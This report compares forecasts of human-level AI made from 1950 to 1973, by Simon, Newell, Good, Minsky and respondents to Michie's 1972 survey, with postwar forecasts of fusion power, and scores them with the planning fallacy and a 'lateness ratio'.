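# Early AI forecasts compared with postwar forecasts for fusion power, spaceflight and nuclear technology

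## The question and how a forecast is scored

Between 1950 and the late 1970s, several founders of artificial intelligence predicted when human-level AI would arrive, usually within a few decades. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work an adult human can do. The early dates passed without such a machine, and people still cite them as a reason to distrust forecasts about AI. In the same years, physicists, aerospace engineers and government planners predicted dates for fusion power stations, landings on Mars, nuclear-powered aircraft and fleets of supersonic airliners, and many of those dates were missed too. Comparing the records can help show whether the AI pioneers made a mistake particular to their field or one that forecasters in other fields also made.

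In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) quotes him in a booklet on the early fusion conferences. In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He had written the speech with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Neither a fusion power station nor a computer chess champion arrived on time. The question is whether the same mistake lay behind both forecasts.

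### What each explanation predicts

Under the generic-bias explanation, people who forecast any new technology make the same errors, and AI researchers were no exception. If that is right, AI should have fallen behind its forecasts by roughly the same factor as reactors and spacecraft did.

Alternatively, something about AI may have misled its forecasters. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the original predictions and several histories of the field, and found two possible causes. Some early researchers believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would also understand the core of human intellect. Some also thought that learning how humans think was a minor problem that would take only years. Aircraft designers had no occasion to make either mistake. So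 if AI was special, its forecasts should have missed by more than the others, or in a different way. For example, a machine might reach the predicted milestone but be useless for anything else.

Funding is another possible explanation for the optimistic forecasts, since fusion, spaceflight and AI research all depended on money from agencies, military services and legislatures. The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, remark that promoters of large government construction projects may deliberately understate cost and time to win approval. If researchers did the same, their public forecasts should be more optimistic than their private ones. A pessimistic private memo behind an optimistic public promise is good evidence that a researcher was overselling the work. But private optimism doesn't rule out the influence of funding, because funders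 who choose the most hopeful applicants will fill a field with researchers who sincerely believe their optimistic forecasts.

### The planning fallacy

The best-known candidate for a shared mistake is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, traced it to the kind of evidence people use. People rely on the details of the project at hand ("singular information") and neglect how similar projects turned out ("distributional information"), even when they have both. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from the details an "internal" approach and forecasting from similar projects an "external" one. These later became known as the inside view and the outside view, as in Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*.

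Estimates from the inside view come out too early because planners ignore risks that are unlikely individually but likely to cause a delay together. A building, for example, opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose a project has ten such risks, independent of each other, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a delay. The chance of avoiding all ten delays is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so the project runs late roughly two times in three. Kahneman and Tversky warn that adding a margin for slippage seldom fixes this, because people adjust too little from their initial estimate.

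Kahneman experienced this difference himself on a team that was writing a school curriculum. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the team first forecast it would take about two years. He then asked a colleague named Seymour, who had known about comparable teams all along, how they had fared. According to McKinsey Quarterly, Seymour put the failure rate at 40 percent and the time to completion at seven to ten years.

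Buehler and his co-authors measured the effect in 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for a best estimate of the submission date, plus a date if everything went as well as it could and another if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. Leaving out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, the best estimates averaged 33.9 days and the actual times 55.5 days. Fewer than a third of students met their best estimate, and about half missed even their worst-case date. Students who predicted a longer wait generally had one (the correlation was 0.77), so a forecaster can put tasks in roughly the right order and still date most of them too early.

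In a later experiment in the same paper, Buehler and colleagues told some of a new group of 104 students that they would check the predictions against the results. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average the group felt 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, but finished only 37% of them on time. These results count against the idea that people make optimistic predictions only to please an audience, though no student had a research budget at stake. When other students thought aloud while predicting, 74% of their thoughts concerned the future of the task and 7% their past experience. The bias disappeared when students had to connect relevant past experience to the new prediction. Observers who predicted someone else's finishing time, by contrast, guessed too late. If the planning fallacy affected the postwar forecasts, people outside a project should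 have been more cautious than the people inside it.

It isn't obvious that much of this applies to Bhabha and Simon. A student controls the pace of a thesis, knows the steps, and can look at a great many finished ones, but nobody in 1957 could list the steps to a champion chess program. Kahneman and Tversky set such cases apart as "essentially unique", and one of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukemia. In these cases the expert has little or no track record to consult, so ignoring past cases can't explain why a forecast date was too early.

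Simon and Bhabha were both predicting what a whole field would do, which is mostly other people's work, and the Waterloo observers were pessimistic about other people's work. Simon was writing problem-solving programs himself, so the participant's role probably fits him better than it fits Bhabha, who was a conference president. Bhabha did look at a past case, reminding his audience that the first fission reactor was not yet fifteen years old. This is a kind of outside view, but it draws on only one project, which was unusually quick.

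### The lateness ratio

Kahneman and Tversky did suggest a way to compare projects that seem to have nothing in common. The costs of developing two different technologies are hard to set side by side, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets are easier, since an overrun reflects how realistic the planners were. The lateness ratio applies the same idea to dates. Call the years between the making of a forecast and the date it names the forecast interval. Then

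$$\text{lateness ratio} = \frac{\text{years the event actually took}}{\text{forecast interval}}$$

with both counted from the year of the forecast. Suppose an engineer announced in 1960 that a pocket device for desalting seawater would be on sale by 1970. The forecast interval is 10 years. If the device went on sale in 1985, it took 25 years and the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and anything below 1 means the event came early. Where a forecaster said "within ten years", the interval is the full ten, which is the generous reading. Measured this way, the Waterloo students come out at about 1.6, taking their average actual time over their average best estimate.

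If nobody has built the device by December 2026, the score has a lower bound of 6.6, which is the 66 years elapsed divided by the 10 forecast. That bound exceeds a final score of 2.5, but a bound of 2 can't be ranked against 2.5, because the event may happen next year or never. A forecast whose date hasn't passed has a bound below 1, so we can't judge it yet.

Short forecasts also score worse than long ones for the same delay. Five years' lateness gives a ratio of 2 on a five-year forecast and 1.25 on a twenty-year forecast. The effect is larger for events that haven't happened. If a second engineer in 1960 had given the desalting device forty years instead of ten, that forecast would now score a little over 1.6, against the first engineer's 6.6, even though the device doesn't exist in either case. This is a reasonable way to score boldness, but a field whose members often said "ten years"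 will look worse than one whose members often said "twenty", so it helps to consider the number of years each forecast was off as well.

### Capability, deployment and conditions

Two forecasts can have the same ratio but fail for unrelated reasons. A capability error is a forecast that failed because the thing could not be done by the date named. Simon's forecast is a clear case, because no program in 1967 could have beaten the world chess champion, however much anyone had been willing to pay.

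A deployment error is a forecast that failed because something technically possible was not built, bought or used on the scale predicted. The short essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* mentions one example, commuting by helicopter, which is possible but which hardly anyone does. It argues that the main difficulty in predicting technology is knowing what people will want to do with an invention. It adds that this can also make forecasts too low, as it did for cars, railways, computers and wireless telephones, which all spread further than expected. The generic-bias explanation therefore can't simply be that technologists always promise too much. A failure caused by cost could fit either kind of error, so this report counts any failure to spread as a deployment error once somebody has made the technology work at any price.

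A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, usually a level of funding. For example, a laboratory director might promise a working reactor in fifteen years if the budget doubles. If the legislature cuts the budget instead, the lack of a reactor doesn't refute the forecast. Simon's chess forecast had a condition unrelated to money. In the wording reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), it applied "unless the rules bar it from competition", but the rules were not what held computers back.

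A forecast has to state its conditions when it is made, or any failure can be excused later. Kahneman and Tversky observed that experts habitually assume normal circumstances without saying so, then announce that "all bets are off" once circumstances change. The Waterloo students similarly blamed their own past misses on outside, temporary and one-off causes. A scientist who blames a missed date on funding that never came may be right, but the miss still counts unless the original forecast was conditional on that funding.

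### Vague wording and missing probabilities

A forecast can be scored only if it is clear enough, and many are not. Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he learned little from past exercises. The first obstacle was their wording. One forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another from the same year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Bhabha's forecast of a "method" for releasing fusion energy is also ambiguous, because the method could be a hot gas that gives off neutrons in a laboratory or a power station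 that sells electricity.

Treating every statement as a predicted date makes the scoring worse. A follow-up study commissioned by Muehlhauser did this, according to the footnotes to Open Philanthropy's edition of the essay. It scored a 1975 forecast about the antennas at deep-space stations in 1985 as thirteen years wrong, because the antennas had already been in place in 1972. The lateness ratio therefore suits only forecasts that something new will first happen by some year.

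Missing probabilities are harder to repair. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and badly overconfident if they claimed 90%, but Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often gave no confidence at all, or gave it in words like "possibly" and "likely". In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance", and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Later surveys ask for probabilities. The 2016 survey of AI experts that Levermore (2023) scored, for example, asked for the years by which each milestone would be 10, 50 and 90% likely. Simon said only "within ten years". If he privately thought the odds were 60%, one miss is weak evidence about his judgment; if he thought 95%, it is fairly strong evidence. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger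 evidence, but only if the forecasts are a fair sample, and the ones people still quote are not. Muehlhauser found in 2016 that writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known AI predictions.

The main problem in comparing forecasts between fields is that some fields are harder to forecast than others. Muehlhauser notes that forecasters in an easy domain can score better than those in a hard one without being any better at forecasting. A higher lateness ratio for AI than for airliners could therefore mean that AI researchers were more biased, or that they had picked a harder problem. The best remedy would be forecasts by the same people about several technologies at once. Muehlhauser also notes that the old exercises rarely allow a check against a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults by asking experts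 precise questions about politics and economics and collecting probabilities, but the "long-term" forecasts he had scored by 2005 mostly looked only three to five years ahead.

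## Forecasts of artificial intelligence, 1950 to 1973

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer in New York printed English versions of more than sixty Russian sentences while reporters watched. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, thinks machine translation has probably never had more influential publicity. Alan Turing had forecast in 1950 that computers would pass for people in short conversations by about 2000, but the organisers of the demonstration expected results much sooner. Léon Dostert, a Georgetown University language scholar who led the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM, told the press that in five years, "perhaps three", machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages. Hurd added that IBM would build a computer specially for translation in three to five years, according to a press report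 reprinted in Hutchins (1994).

The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "angle" or "coal", so its dictionary entry held both words and a code number that made the program check the ending. The program chose "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Other rules swapped two neighbouring words or left one out. The rules used no context beyond the neighbouring word, no entry had more than two English equivalents, and the sample contained no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so the program could have handled more of them with a bigger dictionary. The reporters preferred the sentences on general subjects, but the team had written dictionary entries to fit those sentences.

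Dostert acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. Still, Hutchins thinks he probably cared most about attracting research money. He received a large grant in 1956, officially from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the Central Intelligence Agency. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. This looks like overselling to a funder, though Dostert may well have believed what he said. He had been a sceptic before the first machine translation conference in 1952 but came back an enthusiast. Other translation researchers were dismissive from the start, and disliked seeing research conducted through newspapers.

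In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the funders had set up, found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. Hutchins considers one of ALPAC's main arguments unfair. The committee complained that text from later Georgetown systems needed heavy editing while the 1954 output had needed none, but the 1954 team had picked its sentences in advance.

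### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Simon's chess forecast of November 1957 was one of four predictions, all for the next ten years. He also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the full wording, which also includes "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

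Simon could point to a working program for nearly all of this. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in formal logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and Fandom's psychology wiki describes one of its proofs as more elegant than the one in the book. In passages reprinted by Conversable Economist, Simon also mentioned a computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", another that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and one at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina. He warned that such successful programs were still very few. He based his ten-year forecast on them and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing".

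Simon never retracted the predictions. In 1998 a philosopher emailed him to ask where he had published the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. He was 82 and may have been defending his reputation, but he was very unlikely to have been seeking a grant, so the reply is some evidence that he meant what he said in 1957.

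### Forecasts of human-level AI

None of the four predictions was about human-level AI, but Simon said in the same speech that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". In his 1960 paper *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

People often quote that line as the height of early AI hype. Muehlhauser (2016) thinks they exaggerate, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, admires Simon's paper for the same argument and reads it as a vision of the machine-aided economy of the late twentieth century. But comparative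 advantage depends on what each party does *relatively* well, so even if machines could do every job, people would still find work where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon's economic argument is therefore compatible with his technical claim, which he introduced with the word "technologically", and it is fair to score that claim as a forecast of something close to human-level AI.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, is the most useful of the early forecasters because he kept giving dates. He also gave ranges and probabilities, and few of his contemporaries gave either. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. The guess was conditional on someone building it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected an "explosion" once such a machine could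 design a better one, with machines taking over all the problems of science. In 1962 he predicted this explosion for 1978, at a cost of $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or roughly 50 million to 5 billion. By 1965 he was saying only that an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass anybody at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not arrive before the end of the century. In 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years.

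Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at MIT, made vaguer forecasts. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

An Air Force study group, which had no AI laboratory to promote, estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported this estimate in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which argued for computers that would work closely with people. He took it to leave about five years to develop this partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

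### The disputed quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would then teach itself to genius level within months. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this a little wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

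Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Decades later he told an interviewer that it was "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at the laboratory, said that the article described demonstrations that never took place and that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser, who collected these accounts, also found obvious errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months unaided when it could barely travel along a straight corridor.

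Minsky's denial isn't conclusive. No copy of the rebuttal seems to have surfaced, and he had an obvious motive to disown the remark once it looked foolish. He later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who liked to say that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's remark back only to 1977, but in April 1972 McCarthy had written to a colleague that it might take five hundred years, or perhaps only five, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. Even that was about seventeen months after the article, and it is evidence of McCarthy's view rather than Minsky's. Stronger support for Minsky's denial is that he had written "within a generation" only three years before the article. The quotation is too doubtful to score, and so is the "fifteen years", which comes from the same reporter.

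### What the rest of the field expected

McCarthy sent his letter to Donald Michie, who directed AI research at Edinburgh and was arranging a conference on the social effects of machine intelligence at Lake Como that June. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie gave participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Participants were to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence. Michie put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the results in *Nature* as Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*.

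Of those who answered Michie's survey, 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that almost all respondents expected it to take more than 20 years, which fits these figures only if most of the first group chose exactly 20. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

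In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) points out that the median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was fifty years, longer than in almost every survey of AI experts between then and 2015. The survey apparently offered only five choices, so someone who meant thirty-five years may have ticked fifty. Grace also noted that nearly three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong by 2015. The fifty-year date, 2022, has since passed, so only the 42% who gave a longer estimate have still not been proved wrong.

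The group Michie polled in 1972 was cautious, and he had no obvious reason to make it look that way, since he knew that James Lighthill's review of British AI research threatened his own funding. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) also called machines "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. But the poll isn't evidence of what the field expected in 1957, because it was taken six years after the ALPAC report, when many researchers had already watched their own programs stall.

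The evidence for the earlier years is thinner. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who described himself as no expert on computers and who later chaired ALPAC. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. The planning fallacy could explain why Pierce, an outsider, was more cautious, but Shannon had worked on chess programs himself and was nearly as doubtful.

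In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 95 forecasts of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive about 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whatever the year. Experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from those in forecasts that had already failed. If that pattern is real, an expert's date is very weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

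Muehlhauser doubts that the collection can support strong conclusions. In a later version with 65 forecasts, only five came from the first generation of AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the original set, and one of the institute's founders belonged to the futurists' circle. People with other contacts might have found different forecasts. Muehlhauser came across several that were missing from the collection, and he often found that secondary accounts didn't match the originals. Most early AI papers gave no dates, which leaves a larger gap. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to publish a date, so Simon and Minsky may look typical only because they gave dates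 when others didn't.

### Why the pioneers were optimistic

Simon and his colleagues generalised from programs that worked on small problems, where it was hard to see how fast the difficulty grows. A chess program of the period listed its possible moves, the possible replies to each, and so on, then scored the resulting positions. If there are about $b$ legal moves at each turn, looking $d$ moves ahead means examining roughly $b^d$ positions. With $b = 30$, looking four moves ahead takes 810,000 positions and looking eight ahead takes about 656 billion. Doubling a computer's speed lets it search only about a fifth of a move further in the same time. Programmers found ways to skip unpromising lines, but the growth stayed exponential.

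Michie called this "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of the AI researcher, and thought almost the whole craft consisted of fighting it with knowledge. In one of McCarthy's puzzles, the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program that tries arrangements one by one could not finish in any practical time on a large enough board. But the two missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no, whatever the size of the board. Nobody in 1973 knew how to make a program find that kind of shortcut for itself.

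Programs did very well when people supplied the knowledge. DENDRAL, a Stanford program, identified chemical compounds. One ether had 11,428,365 possible structures. DENDRAL used its stored theory of chemical stability and readings from a mass spectrometer to reduce these to 22,366, and one further measurement left a single structure. But knowledge about ethers is no help with other subjects, and translation needed knowledge of nearly everything. Michie borrowed an example in which city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A French translator has to work out who "they" are to choose between *ils* and *elles*, and can't do so using a rule about neighbouring words.

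The belief that chess held the core of human intellect misled researchers into ranking tasks by how hard they feel to people. Michie argued that a lifetime of barely noticed practice makes everyone a grandmaster at walking and handling objects, so people think these skills are simple. The Apollo guidance computer could get a spacecraft to the Moon and back because programmers had written a routine for every likely situation. Michie thought sending a robot to the tobacconist and back was much harder, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Even so, he believed complete but very primitive working models of an intelligent system were "not very far off".

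The limitations of early AI programs were clearer in 1973 than in 1957. Computer scientists had no general account of which problems are subject to combinatorial explosion until Stephen Cook and others began to supply one in 1971. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career working on the limitations that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of mind. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that researchers at MIT discovered the same limitations in the 1970s, when the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that".

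### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a version of this argument in 1965, in a report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that AI projects tended to begin with a striking success on a simple case and then stall, and he thought this was because the programs worked through explicit alternatives according to explicit rules. He argued that a good chess player first notices which part of the board matters, using a background awareness that the player can't spell out, and only then counts out moves. Similarly, people understand an ambiguous sentence from its context without first listing the possible meanings. If skills like these don't consist of rules, adding more rules will not reproduce them, and success on a small problem doesn't show that a program is partway to solving a large one.

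AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus. Some who replied thought him badly misinformed about their programs, and the historian Pamela McCorduck's account tends to support them. In 1967 an MIT chess program beat him, which made the programs look better than he had allowed but had no bearing on his claim about where the method would stall. Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics, but after reading Dreyfus's original report he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the replies often misrepresented them.

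Dreyfus claimed too much. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers programmed with explicit rules. Today's AI systems run on digital computers but acquire most of their skill by training on examples, and they routinely resolve ambiguous pronouns. He was therefore wrong about digital computers in general, though his argument has held up well for those programmed with explicit rules. Shannon came close to this narrower claim in 1961, when he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine in which no single component had an easily described function. Both men's arguments were available to anyone judging Simon's forecast dates in the mid-1960s.

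### How the forecasts turned out

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. According to Scientific American, this was the first time a machine had won a six-game match against a reigning champion. Deep Blue never held the title, but the forecast can reasonably be counted as fulfilled, though it took 40 years instead of ten.

The theorem is harder to date. In October 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which says that a certain short list of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The problem had been open since the 1930s, and good mathematicians had failed to solve it. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 mailing-list post, mentions the proof when scoring the forecasts. The result was new, but little else in mathematics depended on it. The Riemann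 hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is clearly important, and mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026.

But Simon said "discover and prove", and people had stated both of those conjectures long before. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) describes a result that fits Simon's wording better. An OpenAI system produced a way to multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which most experts had believed impossible. The theorem forecast therefore took 39 years to come true on a lenient reading, and up to 69 on a strict one.

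The music forecast has no clear date of fulfillment, because Simon didn't say how many critics had to agree or whether they could know who the composer was. The psychology forecast has failed, since most psychologists still state their theories in words and statistics. It is the only one of the four that looks like a deployment error, because Simon and Newell had shown that a psychological theory could take the form of a program, but most of the profession didn't follow them.

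The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a test of "any work that a man can do". It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. The rise was very fast, but the model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only work that people can do at a computer.

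In the table, Minsky's "generation" counts as a generous 30 years.

| Forecast | Interval (years) | Position in December 2026 | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert 1954: useful translation | 5 | Not by 1966; routine now | More than 2.4 |
| Simon and Newell 1957: chess champion | 10 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell 1957: new theorem | 10 | 1996, or 2026 on a strict reading | 3.9 to 6.9 |
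| Simon and Newell 1957: music | 10 | No clear date | None |
| Simon and Newell 1957: psychology | 10 | Not yet | At least 6.9 |
| Good 1959: useful artificial brain | 20 | Arguably now | About 3.4 |
| Simon 1960: any work | 20 | Not yet | At least 3.3 |
| Air Force group, reported 1960 | 20 | No clear date | None |
| Good 1962: explosion by 1978 | 16 | Not yet, or just starting | At least 4.0 |
| Good 1965: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 35 | Not yet | At least 1.7 |
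| Minsky 1967: AI substantially solved | 30 | Arguably now | About 2.0 |
| Good 1970: ultraintelligent machine in 1994 | 24 | Not yet | At least 2.3 |
| Survey 1972: median answer | 50 | Not yet | At least 1.1 |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Given the proofs of 2026, a reader might say that few compartments of intellect are now out of reach and that Minsky's forecast has come true. The ratio would hardly change, because an event that happens this year scores the same as its current lower bound. The verdict on the Air Force estimate depends on how one reads "it would be 1980 before". If the group meant no earlier than 1980, the estimate was right.

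Simon expected a chess champion by 1967 and, thirteen years later, machines able to do any work. Twenty-nine years have already passed since Deep Blue's win, but his forecast for general ability may still prove no worse than his forecast for chess. Chess took four times as long as he predicted, and the same factor would put "any work" in 2040. He and his colleagues were wrong about the connection between the two. Deep Blue won by examining around 200 million positions a second and could only play chess, and McCune's program was just as narrow. The mathematics of 2026 is closer to what the pioneers had in mind. In November, for example, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited the main ideas of a long-sought algorithm to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that people also use for ordinary office work.

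## Forecasts of controlled fusion, 1955 to 1980

### What a fusion reactor has to do

Fusion releases energy when two light atomic nuclei merge, as they do in the sun. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they merge only if they collide very fast. In practice, this requires heating a thin gas, usually of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), to around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the gas is a plasma, in which the atoms have broken up into charged particles. The plasma must also be dense enough for the nuclei to collide often, and it must stay hot long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it.

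The British physicist John Lawson worked out in 1955 how these requirements trade off. Let $n$ be the number of nuclei per cubic metre and $\tau$ the confinement time, roughly how long the plasma takes to lose its heat. Every reaction needs two nuclei, so fusion power grows as $n^2$. The heat in the plasma grows only as $n$, and it drains away at a rate proportional to $n/\tau$. Fusion therefore outruns the losses when

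$$n^2 F(T) > \frac{n\,G(T)}{\tau}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\tau > \frac{G(T)}{F(T)}$$

where $F$ and $G$ depend only on the fuel and its temperature $T$. A plasma half as dense has to hold its heat twice as long. With $10^{20}$ nuclei per cubic metre, which is a few hundred thousand times thinner than air, a deuterium-tritium plasma at 100 million degrees needs a confinement time of about a second or more.

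The nuclei in a fusion plasma move at over 1,000 miles per second. Unconfined, they would reach the walls of a tube in less than a millionth of a second. *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post 2011), a report that the US Atomic Energy Commission sent to Congress in 1966, gives these figures. Most early designs used magnetic fields to keep the particles off the walls, because a charged particle in a magnetic field spirals along the field lines instead of flying straight.

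### Bhabha's argument from fission

In 1955 Bhabha forecast "a method" for releasing fusion energy, by which he seems to have meant power stations. Time (1955) reported that he expected useful electric power from fusion by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that he was speaking conservatively and that fusion power might come even sooner.

Bhabha had some reason to expect fusion power by 1975. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and Enrico Fermi had a reactor running four years later. The United States exploded a fission bomb in 1945, and by 1954 a small Soviet reactor was supplying electricity. Fission had therefore gone from bomb to electricity in nine years, and Bhabha's forecast allowed fusion 23 years from the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in November 1952.

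The comparison failed because fission is much easier to start. A neutron has no charge, so even a very slow one can enter a uranium nucleus and split it, releasing more neutrons. Fermi's reactor was a stack of uranium and graphite that worked at room temperature. Fusion has no equivalent process, and the hydrogen bomb's method of heating its fuel with a fission bomb is impractical for a power station.

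Bhabha also seems to have misjudged which part of the problem was hard. According to Time, he talked about gentler "triggers" to replace the fission bomb, such as particle accelerators or shaped charges of TNT. These are ways of heating the fuel, and the harder problem turned out to be keeping it hot. He may not have known this, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all kept their fusion research secret. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and knew about the American work, told reporters that fusion was a long-range project unless someone made an unforeseen breakthrough.

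Bhabha had no working device for controlled fusion to extrapolate from, only the hydrogen bomb and the history of a different technology, whereas Simon could point to programs that already proved theorems and played checkers.

### ZETA, 1957 to 1958

British physicists at the Harwell laboratory started up ZETA, then the largest fusion machine in the world, in July 1957. It was a "pinch" machine, in which a strong current ran through plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber and the magnetic field around the current squeezed the plasma away from the walls. Plasmas in earlier machines had rarely lasted more than a few millionths of a second, but ZETA's lasted more than a thousandth, according to *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy* (2018), a history by the international fusion project ITER.

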